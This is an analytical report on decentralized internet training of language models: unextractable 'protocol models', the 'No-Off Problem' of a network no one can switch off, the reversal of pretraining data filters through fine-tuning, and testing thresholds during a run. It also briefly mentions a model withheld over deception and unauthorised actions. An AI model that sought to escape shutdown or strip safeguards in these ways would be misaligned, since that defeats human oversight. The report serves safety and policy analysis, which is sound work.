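Long doubts that companies will keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because they eventually have to earn the money back. He doesn't expect volunteers to supply enough computing power to replace them either. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations a second) in March 2020, while the chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaFLOPS.

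He therefore wants to reward contributors with ownership. Their shares would be transferable credentials needed to use the model. The model would stay spread across the contributors' machines, which would answer requests together.

Two properties define what Long calls a protocol model:

- Several parties can train it together without having to trust one another.
- Nobody can ever extract the full weights from the network.

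The second property is meant to protect contributors' income, and any safety benefit is a by-product. One data centre can run a finished model more cheaply than machines scattered across the internet can. A contributor who had the full weights could therefore open a cheaper service, and the credentials would lose most of their value. People who expected this to happen wouldn't contribute.

Long also sets a standard for the second property. Extracting a usable model must cost more computing than training one from scratch.

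### Splitting a model across home connections

Pluralis has since built a system called Agora, which cuts a model into consecutive groups of layers, or *stages*. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of machine. A *worker* has a graphics card and holds one stage. A *trainer*, which holds no weights, sends a passage of text to a worker in the first stage, receives the intermediate results, and forwards them to a worker in the next stage, continuing until a worker in the last stage calculates the prediction error. The trainer then contacts the same workers in reverse order so that each can calculate the corrections to its stage. Each stage has several workers, which average a twentieth of their weights every 20 steps to keep their copies similar.

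The difficulty is sending data between stages. In Pluralis-8B, the company's main demonstration, the intermediate results for one 4,096-token passage came to 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total. A 200-megabit-per-second connection needs more than three seconds to send that, while a typical worker in the run needed about 0.28 seconds to do its calculation. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) address this by restricting the model so that whatever passes between stages can be written with far fewer numbers, in a form every machine knows in advance. Pluralis-8B sent about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, which cut the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

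Larger models should make this easier. Doubling the width of the model doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculation in each stage, which leaves more time to transfer data while the stages are calculating. *ResBM* (2026), a paper from another group, presents a different compression method, which engineers are building into a network called IOTA.

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. Node0-7.5B, in September 2025, used 36.6 billion tokens and, according to Pluralis, more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Pluralis-8B followed in May 2026. Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, was a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens.

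Pluralis-8B is the best-documented example. It has 8.6 billion weights, and 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train it on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Only about 60 took part at any time. For the same computing capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a standard cluster. Its prediction error stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a data centre, which Pluralis ran for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison model used the same compression, so the small gap reflects the effect of unreliable machines and connections, but not of the compression.

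### Who had Pluralis-8B

Pluralis evidently held the full weights, although no contributor did. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, which contain 20 of the model's 32 layers. Pluralis ran all 24 machines in the first and last stages, plus four in each middle stage, and saved every stage to cloud storage at regular intervals. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but concede elsewhere that the run "was not decentralized".

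Pluralis could therefore test the model, publish it or keep it private, and no contributor could upload a full copy before it decided. A contributor who rejoined often enough to see all five middle stages would still have had to train replacements for the other 12 layers. Nobody appears to have measured what that would cost.

The run shows that strangers can help train a model of this size without receiving it, but it doesn't show that a model can be kept from everyone, including the organisation that starts the run.

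### Making collected pieces useless

Removing Pluralis from this position creates a new problem. If contributors can join every stage, someone can leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every stage, then assemble the whole model.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, calculate how likely this is. Let p be the share of all machines that the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages. If the network assigns machines to stages at random in each of T rounds, the chance of collecting every stage is

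[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

Training and use take so many rounds that even a small attacker is almost certain to collect every piece of the model eventually. The proposed defence is to keep changing the weights so that old and new pieces are incompatible but the model behaves the same.

For example, one stage might end by multiplying by 6 and the next begin by multiplying by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The network picks a random number, 2, then multiplies the first weight by it and divides the second by it. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, and their product is still 30. Later the network does the same with 4, which gives 48 and 0.625. Someone who combines the 12 from the earlier round with the 0.625 from the later one gets 7.5 instead of 30. In a real model the weights form large matrices, and the network uses random invertible matrices in place of 2 and 4. The machines delete each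 random matrix after applying it.

Neighbouring stages do know the latest matrix, so an attacker can still combine pieces from adjacent rounds. New arrivals therefore have to wait two rounds. In models built like today's language models, the attacker needs every stage within three consecutive rounds. The chance of that in any one such window is

q = [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S

and over T rounds it is about 1 − (1 − q)^(T − 2).

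With 20 stages, ten copies of each and a new matrix every 30 seconds, a million rounds take almost a year. Over that time, an attacker with 1% of the machines would have about a one in 500,000 chance of success. With 2% the chance rises to 13%, and with 5% success is practically certain within a day. Long and colleagues say they rely on most participants being honest, but under random assignment even 95% honest machines would be far too few. They suggest keeping each machine in one stage, which would help, but the network would then need a way to recognise an owner who returns under another name. The defence also does not protect against a participant who has machines in every stage at once, as Pluralis did.

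### What the experiments found

Long and colleagues first applied 10,000 of these changes to two small published models, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights and Llama 3.2 with one billion. The models' predictions stayed practically the same, as long as each machine kept a high-precision copy of its weights to stop rounding errors from building up. For the Llama model, a change every 30 seconds slowed responses by about 3% and used 10% more graphics memory. When three versions of GPT-2 were trained with the changes, their error was within 0.01 of what it was without them, and training took 1.6% longer.

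They then simulated an attack by assembling a Llama model from incompatible pieces. At first it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Further training repaired it, but took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same modest quality.

This fails Long's own standard, because repairing the stolen pieces costs only 60% as much as training the model. That would still deter most attackers if the model had cost $100 million, but the protection matters little for a small model. Pluralis-8B took 3.08 × 10²² operations to train, which would cost about $43,000 at the chip speed and rental price used in the Consilience estimate. Anyone willing to spend $26,000 on repairing stolen pieces could probably afford the full $43,000.

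The 60% figure also applies only to the best attack that the designers tried. They mention a less demanding one, which works if the same text passes through the network in two different rounds, but consider it impractical and easy to prevent. They ran all their experiments on single machines and didn't test attacks that exploit timing or other leaks from real hardware. Pluralis-8B doesn't provide those tests either, because Avraham and colleagues describe unextractable models as an extension of their system, and the run used a different optimizer from the one in these training experiments. The method also doesn't prevent people from training an imitation on a model's answers, which requires no weights.

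### What a network could control, and what it would give up

If the method worked, a network could do most of what a company does with a hosted model. It could issue credentials to one group after another, screen requests, cancel a user's access, or refuse access to everyone. Contributors would hold pieces of the model from the first day of training, but the complete model would stay unreleased until the network decided to release it.

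It is less clear that anyone would be willing to use these powers. Pluralis' *A Third Path* lists "universal guaranteed access" among the benefits of Protocol Learning, and a network can't guarantee access and also withhold the model. Contributors would have earned their credentials by paying for electricity and hardware, and withholding the model would make those credentials worthless. Transferable credentials are also a poor basis for staged access, since a tester could sell one to someone the network had meant to admit later.

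Testing would also suffer. OpenAI was able to retrain gpt-oss as an attacker would because it had the weights. In an unextractable network, outsiders could not do this, and participants could do it only together. In a statement on the wider effects of their work, Long and colleagues write that the method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations, and that it could help those who want to run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. They propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules on its use and publish measurements. These suggestions are sensible, but they depend on people who earn money from the model.

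### The No-Off Problem

A company can switch off a hosted model by cutting power to its servers. Long points out that a model spread over many owners keeps running as long as the owners still online together hold all its parts. He calls this the *No-Off Problem* and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal.

He writes that all participants would have to withdraw their computers within a short time. Removing every copy of one stage would be enough, since the model can't run with a stage missing, but this is hard to arrange by persuading people one at a time. If a model has 20 stages with ten copies each, and each of the 200 machines independently leaves with a probability of one half, the chance that at least one copy of every stage remains is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)²⁰, or 98%. In principle, 20 machines, one for each stage, could keep the model running. If the network also keeps saved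 copies of the stages, new participants can restore any missing stage.

Payments make matters worse because contributors would give up profits by leaving, and each departure opens a paid place for somebody else. Long is particularly worried about a model that can influence people, because it might persuade them to supply more computers. He adds that the better a network becomes at checking contributors' work, the less outsiders could do to disrupt a dangerous run in an emergency.

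Pluralis treats the same resilience as a goal. Its *Overview* of Agora says that if a government had cloud contracts revoked at short notice, training should slow down rather than halt. Pluralis-8B partly met this goal. Contributor machines left 607 times, sometimes many at once, and the model recovered without intervention after one mass departure around step 40,000. The vacant places were also in demand, with 612 internet addresses applying and 208 getting in.

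But Pluralis-8B had an off switch, because Pluralis ran the first and last stages and issued the short-lived permits that contributors' machines needed to connect to one another. The company ended the run after 60,000 steps, although the schedule for the step size extended to 154,900. The No-Off Problem describes a network that doesn't exist yet, and Pluralis would have to give up those roles to create one. Its 13-billion-weight run came closer to such a network by sending intermediate results directly between workers instead of through the company's trainers.

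### Does such a network lower the overall risk?

Long concludes that, despite the No-Off Problem, Protocol Learning would make advanced AI less dangerous than it is when a few companies control it. His argument has four main premises.

Long first argues that Protocol Learning would remove the risk of hidden faults, whether planted or unnoticed, because its design and data are public. Companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users can't tell whether a model has such faults. Openness wouldn't remove the risk entirely, though, because nobody can read 500 billion tokens or tell from a list of the data what the model has learned from it. A hostile contributor could also corrupt the training without appearing anywhere in the public design. Pluralis checks that machines run unmodified software, but it describes its defence against such contributors as "not yet implemented". Openness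 about data also doesn't require unextractable weights. BigScience published its plans and then BLOOM's weights, so outsiders could examine the model as well as the plans.

The next premise is that many participants would share control over changes to the model. Such sharing doesn't require secret weights either, as BigScience again shows. But Long ties ownership to computing, and he notes that large data centres can join such a network, so the companies whose power he wants to limit could buy the biggest share. Under his rule, Pluralis would have owned most of Pluralis-8B by itself. Its dashboard put its share of the computing capacity at 92% early in the run. Later, its machines in the first and last stages alone made up 30%, and its total was about 56% if its machines in the middle stages were of the same type.

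The third premise is that nobody can extract the model, so nobody can strip out its safeguards and spread a harmful version. Unextractable weights are essential here and would help, because malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss begins with a copy of the weights. But so far the claim that weights can't be extracted is supported only by simulations on models of up to about 1.5 billion weights. The participants could also agree to a harmful modification if it paid well enough.

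Finally, Long argues that if pooled computers can exceed any company's resources, there will be less of a race, because rivals will see that cooperation gives better results and will have less reason to cut corners. His evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the chips Meta planned to buy. This shows that payments can attract a great deal of hardware, but Bitcoin machines perform one specialised calculation and barely need to communicate, so they are no use for training a language model. The computers in Pluralis-8B had a combined capacity of about 0.04 exaFLOPS. Long's figure for Meta is nearly 9,000 times as large, though Pluralis had capped the number of contributors.

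Even a very large network might not ease the competition to develop AI. Companies could respond to a new competitor by moving faster, and several networks could compete for the same contributors. Long himself expects market forces to push contributors towards the most useful models at the lowest cost. The same pressure leads companies to skimp on safety tests.

Openness and shared control are worth having, but a network can have both without secret weights. The argument is weakest in the two premises that do depend on Long's design. They are unproven, and he has to weigh them against a risk that the design makes worse.

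### Control of release or control of shutdown

In the data-parallel runs, an organisation could stop the training but couldn't control who got the weights. An unextractable network, by contrast, could control who uses the model and when, but if it worked as Long intends, nobody might be able to switch the model off.

Nobody can switch off downloaded copies of an open model either, but a copy improves only if somebody pays to train it further, whereas a profitable network could keep training the model it runs. Pluralis-8B avoided the trade-off between controlling a model's release and being able to shut it down, because Pluralis kept two essential stages on its own machines. Contributors had to trust the company with both release and shutdown, which is the kind of dependence that Protocol Learning is supposed to end.

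## Safety choices made before and during training

Contributors to a data-parallel run have every version of the weights as soon as it exists. Companies can test a finished model, stage access to it or withhold it, but an initiator who wants similar protection has to arrange it before or during training. There are five main ways to try.

| Procedure | When | What it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
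| Filtering the training text | Before the run | A definition of the unwanted knowledge and a program that recognises it | The initiator |
| Forecasting abilities | Before the run | Small trial models, a test and a limit | The initiator |
| Testing checkpoints against a threshold | During the run | Testers, a threshold and a working way to pause | Whoever sets the threshold and whoever can pause the run |
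| Delaying publication | During the run | Another way to supply newcomers with the weights | Whoever controls the uploads |
| Restricting the final stage | At the end | Approved machines | The initiator |

### Leaving knowledge out

If the training text contains almost nothing on a dangerous subject, no checkpoint will contain much knowledge of it, so it matters less who holds the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model still lacks that knowledge after an attacker fine-tunes it. The team, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each.

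The filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for terms on a list, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of documents pass and stay in the training text. The rest go to a small classifier, which removes those it classifies as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the program flags.

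The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that models could guess. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

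The attack was 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removes. The filtered models resisted it far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid some of those added safeguards but left the filtered models as ignorant of the removed material as before.

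The filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, so a search tool can supply what training left out. O'Brien and colleagues also think that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Filtering would probably not have prevented the deception and unauthorised actions that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

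### How durable the ignorance is

Computing costs are not much of an obstacle to reversing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that 10,000 training steps, which they treat as enough to recover the lost ability, would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues present the same number of steps as an amount of training that their models resisted.

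Maiwald and colleagues then ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion weights. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the performance and cost at most about $80 in chip time, even for the largest model.

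More precise data filtering leaves a model initially less capable in the filtered subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute.

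Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training against the unwanted knowledge. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring a billion-weight model to the prediction error of an unfiltered one. The attacker needed 100,000 tokens with document filtering alone and 2.09 million with the extra steps. That is about 20 times as many, but only about 0.01% of the text in the original training.

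Glarou and Jaggi's figure for filtering alone is about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two aren't comparable. The models differ in size, and predicting medical prose as well as an unfiltered model does is easier than answering specialist questions. At the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longest attack, the model they had trained against medicine still did worse on medical questions than the one that was only filtered.

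In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the tamper resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't come from the filtering itself.

If computing is cheap, the remaining difficulty is finding the right text. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A filter may therefore stop people without expert help, but it is weak protection against a group that has it.

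### A data list that anyone can check

Outsiders usually have to take a company's word that its model passed a safety test. A training network can make its choice of text easier to verify by publishing a list of every file with its checksum. Anyone can then download the files, confirm that they match the list, and search them for material that the filter should have caught. Contributors can also confirm that their machines are receiving the listed files. Contributors can do all this before training starts, while refusing to take part still makes a difference.

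Outsiders could also see the filter's errors. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives the example of a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed belonged to the subject, and it discarded over 8% of the training data. A network might loosen such a filter to keep useful text, and outsiders could see what the change let back in.

However, the list shows only what contributors are supposed to train on. Gauntlet penalises contributors to Covenant-72B who neglect their assigned text, but it might still accept an update based mostly on that text with a little forbidden material mixed in.

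Someone who forks the model can completely undo the filtering by training a published checkpoint on the missing subject. A published list of the training documents may help them, because comparing it with the public collection the documents came from shows which ones are missing. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they had removed. The more a network reveals about its filtering, the easier the filtering is both to check and to reverse. The network could show the removed material only to selected reviewers, but everyone else would then have to trust them.

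The networks already meet part of the condition, because they name their sources. Nous Research lists six public collections for the runs after Consilience, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, "with more to come". Lidin and colleagues name DCLM as the source of the main training text for Covenant-72B. *Deep Ignorance* used a version of the same collection, so the organisers of a similar run could reuse its filter with little effort. The accounts of the runs by Nous, Prime Intellect and Covenant AI do not appear to describe any filter for dangerous knowledge. These groups may have used one without describing it, and the public collections had already been filtered, mostly for quality.

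### Forecasting what a run will produce

An initiator could also try to predict the model's abilities and cancel or redesign the run before any contributor joins. The usual method is to train several small models on the planned text, test each one, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the size of the full model.

Forecasting a large model's performance from smaller ones has worked at least once on a large scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Results on individual problems were less regular than the average.

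A thousandth of the computing used to train Covenant-72B would be enough to train a model with two billion weights on 40 billion tokens. At the chip speed and rental price assumed for Consilience, training the smaller model would cost about $660, so an initiator could easily afford several trial models.

Many abilities don't follow a predictable curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined results from earlier studies and found that performance on most of the tasks didn't scale predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Forecasters therefore need to check whether a dangerous ability scales reliably before they try to predict it.

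Forecasts are more accurate when the trial models use the same training text as the full run. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models trained on the same text tend to have equal abilities when their prediction error is equal. This does not hold when the text differs, as with Consilience and Covenant-72B, which should have had nearly the same error but got very different scores on MMLU. Changing the text partway through training, as Covenant-72B did for annealing, therefore makes the forecast less reliable.

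Small models may also be too weak to provide any warning. If every trial model guesses on a hard test, the scores stay flat and can't be used to predict where they will start to rise. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their subject because they couldn't afford models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning the small models on the task is one way around this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, this makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would.

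Abilities can also appear suddenly while the prediction error falls smoothly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success in predicting when they will appear, but only in 466 training runs of small models on simple tasks. Even in those runs, a forecasting system calibrated under one set of conditions was no longer well calibrated under another, which casts doubt on whether it would work for a model with 72 billion weights.

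Better forecasts become possible after the run has started. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its errors on individual tokens. The program's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Published checkpoints provide the history this method needs, so outsiders could make the forecast as easily as the initiator, but by then contributors already have early versions of the model.

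None of these methods determines what others will do with the model afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training produced large differences between models that had used similar amounts of computing. A forecast for the base model should therefore allow for large changes from later training.

Nous planned small trial runs to compare mixtures of training text, and mentions only quality as their purpose. It could also test the trial models for dangerous knowledge and change the mixture if they learned it too readily. For now, a forecast is more useful for comparing mixtures in this way, or for deciding when to start testing, than as proof that a run will be safe.

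### Testing while the run continues

Testing during the run measures the model instead of predicting how it will turn out, but the result comes late. If a network publishes a checkpoint every eight hours and a thorough test takes five days, about 15 newer checkpoints will be out by the time the testers report. In a run like Covenant-72B, which produced a new version roughly every 21 minutes, contributors would have about 340 newer versions by then.

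Pausing until each result arrives would solve this, but every eight hours of training would then take 128 hours, making the run 16 times as long. Testing every checkpoint without pausing would require about 15 teams working in parallel.

The initiator can instead set the threshold early enough to allow for the delay. Let C be the score at which the model would be dangerous, g the number of points outsiders could add by further training, and r the number of points the score rises per day. If a new test starts every D days and takes T days, the run should stop when a result reaches

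A = C − g − r · (D + T)

The last term covers the worst case, in which the model passes A just after the testers copy it. They miss this until the next test, which takes another T days to report. With a danger level of 50 points, an allowance of 8 points for outsiders, a rise of 0.4 points a day and back-to-back five-day tests, the run should stop at 38 points.

Assuming that a model's capabilities will rise steadily during training is risky. Covenant-72B gained 4.6 points on MMLU during annealing, which would have taken little more than a day at the usual pace. A five-day test that started with annealing would have finished more than three days after annealing ended. A safer approach would be to pause before annealing, anneal a copy of the model on trusted machines and test that copy. A single five-day pause would lengthen a run of 81 days or more by only about 6% at most.

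Experiments measuring how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes using results from older models to work out how ordinary test scores relate to that help, then estimating the danger of a new version from its scores. Researchers would repeat the human experiment as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a preset threshold. A network could then run the ordinary tests on every checkpoint. The estimate would be least reliable for a model unlike the older ones, so such a model would most need a full experiment.

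An advantage of publishing checkpoints is that anyone can test them and announce the results without the initiator's permission. METR, by contrast, reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement. Outside testers still can't stop the run, so the initiator should say in advance which result triggers a pause, who judges it and who carries it out. The software must also prevent a pause from triggering another checkpoint upload, since Psyche, for example, uploads one at the end of an epoch.

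Covenant AI responded to quality measurements during its run, but no threshold for dangerous abilities has been found in accounts of Covenant-72B or of the Psyche and Prime Intellect runs. Nous Research published Hermes 4.3's answers on RefusalBench, a test where Nous counts being helpful and aligned with the user's values as success. The test came after training, and its purpose was nearly the opposite of a test meant to justify withholding a model.

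### Delaying publication or restricting the last stage

A network could also delay publishing each checkpoint until it has been tested. If tests took five days and the delay were six, the initiator would have a day to act on each result before outsiders could download the checkpoint. If the network produced a checkpoint every eight hours, about 18 would be awaiting publication at any time. Selected testers could get them early, much as governments got Mistral Large 4 before its weights were public.

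The delay does not restrict contributors, who have all 18 versions and newer ones. In a permissionless run, outsiders who can afford it can also avoid the delay by joining. The delay works best in an allowlisted run whose members have agreed to keep the weights private, though a single leak would still make it ineffective.

Prime Intellect in effect delayed publishing INTELLECT-1, by a week for the finished model and apparently longer for the intermediate checkpoints. There is no known report that the company used this time to test for dangerous abilities. Covenant AI also published its intermediate checkpoints, but it is unclear whether the company waited before doing so.

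The opposite approach is to restrict the final stage of training. Strangers do the long and expensive part, and then the initiator moves a checkpoint to approved machines for annealing, conversation training or reinforcement learning. Only approved contributors receive the final version, so the initiator can test it for as long as it wants before releasing it to everyone else, release it in stages or withhold it.

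Covenant AI did something similar when it produced the chat version outside the network. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU before conversation training and 67.4% afterwards, though the second test included example questions. The chat version scored 64.7% on an instruction-following test, and Lidin and colleagues credit the extra training with significant progress on harder tests of this kind. These results suggest that keeping the chat version private would have withheld a more usable assistant but hardly any additional knowledge, since contributors already had the base model.

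A contributor could also repeat the stage. Under the same cost assumptions, training a 72-billion-weight model on another 14.8 billion tokens takes about 4,400 chip-hours and costs just under $9,000. The restriction is more useful if the last stage is a long reinforcement learning run or depends on private data, because a fork can't cheaply reproduce either.

Nous and Prime Intellect used their networks for the last stage of training, in Hermes 4.3 and INTELLECT-2 respectively. Both companies could have kept that stage on their own machines. Nous did so for a second version of Hermes 4.3, but released both versions.

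## How capable these models are, and whether the lost interval matters

Filtering, tests and delays take time and money, and the training networks don't appear to have used any of them against dangerous abilities. Whether that was a mistake depends on what their models can do and how much that adds to the abilities of models anyone can already download.

### The size of the runs

Training compute, calculated as six FLOP per weight per token, lets us compare models trained by networks with those trained by companies, though Consilience showed that it is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025.

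| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience, as run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 |
| Consilience, as planned | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 100 |

Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, and the largest models since then have probably used more.

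Publicity for internet runs usually gives the number of weights, which can mislead readers about how much compute went into training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights from Macrocosmos, the company that builds the IOTA network. Training ran on 48 rented graphics processors in five American data centres and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. It used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 had a tenth as many weights but used 90 times as much compute. Cruz presents Orion as a test of the system, and the plan is to admit strangers later.

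0G Labs (2026) claims the record for DiLoCoX-107B, a model with 107 billion weights that it trained in July 2025. Its press release gives no token count, so readers can't calculate the compute. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan to train a far larger model on the subnet that had hosted Covenant-72B, but it is unclear whether that run started. At a Bittensor conference in September 2026, the project Chutes presented a model with 8 billion weights that had cost $6,500 to train, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). Covenant-72B therefore still seems to be the largest completed internet run whose compute anyone can check.

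### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest decentralised runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If frontier models use G times as much compute as the networks, and both trends continue, the networks catch up after

t = ln(G) / ln(20 / 5)

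years. For G = 1,000 this gives five years, close to Epoch's own figure of five and a half. The result depends heavily on the networks' growth rate. If they grew tenfold a year, catching up would take ten years.

Recent growth has been slower than the long-term trend. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, used eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year, and at that rate the gap never closes. Two runs are weak evidence, but Epoch's trend begins at a time when runs were tiny and their compute was easy to multiply.

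Epoch thinks the problem of slow connections can be solved. Home connections upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, a network that exchanged every update uncompressed would need 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-weight model like DeepSeek V3. Compressing updates and letting each participant train alone for long stretches remove most of this delay. Epoch calculates that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's design handle about 64 times as much compute, and that exchanging updates while training continues would add another factor of four. Together, these changes would support a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Matching Grok 4 would require further techniques, which Epoch expects to work but nobody has yet combined at scale.

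Adding machines also makes each one less useful. With DiLoCo, going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the pattern continued, a network of N nodes would need about N^0.195 times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result, or about six times as much with 10,000 nodes.

Epoch considers the supply of computers a harder limit. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. (Epoch gives that peak as 2.4 exaFLOPS, twice Long's figure.) With equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, a network could reach 3 × 10²⁷. These limits are 50 to 5,000 times the compute of the largest runs so far.

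Epoch's conclusion that the fast growth could last three to six years doesn't fit its own growth rate of 20-fold a year. At that rate, the networks would use up a 50-fold increase in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase in 2.8 years. By then, frontier training growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 16 times the Bitcoin-sized limit. Epoch's main conclusion, that the networks are unlikely to catch up this decade, looks cautious, if anything.

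Big companies may also spread training over several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* discusses the same motive. Such a company owns every copy of the weights and still decides whether to release them, so its runs are not evidence about permissionless ones.

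### What Covenant-72B can do

Lidin and colleagues tested the base model on general knowledge, school science and everyday reasoning, without giving it example questions. They compared it with K2, from the open-source project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, both of similar size and trained in ordinary clusters. The scores are percentages.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | LLaMA-2-70B |
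|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests with 57% of the training compute LLaMA-2-70B used. That is a good result for a model trained over ordinary internet connections. Its lead on MMLU should be treated with some caution, because it was behind both comparison models until annealing, which included training on question answering.

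The chat version also had mixed results. It beat K2's chat version on competition mathematics, 26.3% to 19.1%, but lost on school-level word problems, 63.9% to 79.0%. It scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro. Trinity Large, whose weights are also public, scored 75.3% on that test after post-training, though the two teams' testing methods may differ.

Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, so the largest permissionless run produced a model roughly three years behind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes much the same judgement in issue 449 of his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI*. He thinks people would have enjoyed using this model in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a long way from the frontier". He estimates that it used about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier model. Anthropic would have to compete with a successful network, so Clark has a reason to play down the model,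 but the scores support his judgement. He still thinks the method is worth watching and can imagine that many models on phones and laptops will come from distributed training.

Lidin and colleagues report only tests of general ability. Nobody appears to have published a test of Covenant-72B after hostile fine-tuning like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. People who consider the model harmless are inferring this, reasonably, from its being weaker than other models that can be downloaded.

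### Starting from weights that are already public

INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B started from random weights, so all of their abilities came from training on the network. Hermes 4.3 started from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and INTELLECT-2 from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Both base models were already public, so anyone could get most of the abilities of Hermes 4.3 and INTELLECT-2 before the networks did any training. For these two models, the lost interval covers only what the added training contributed.

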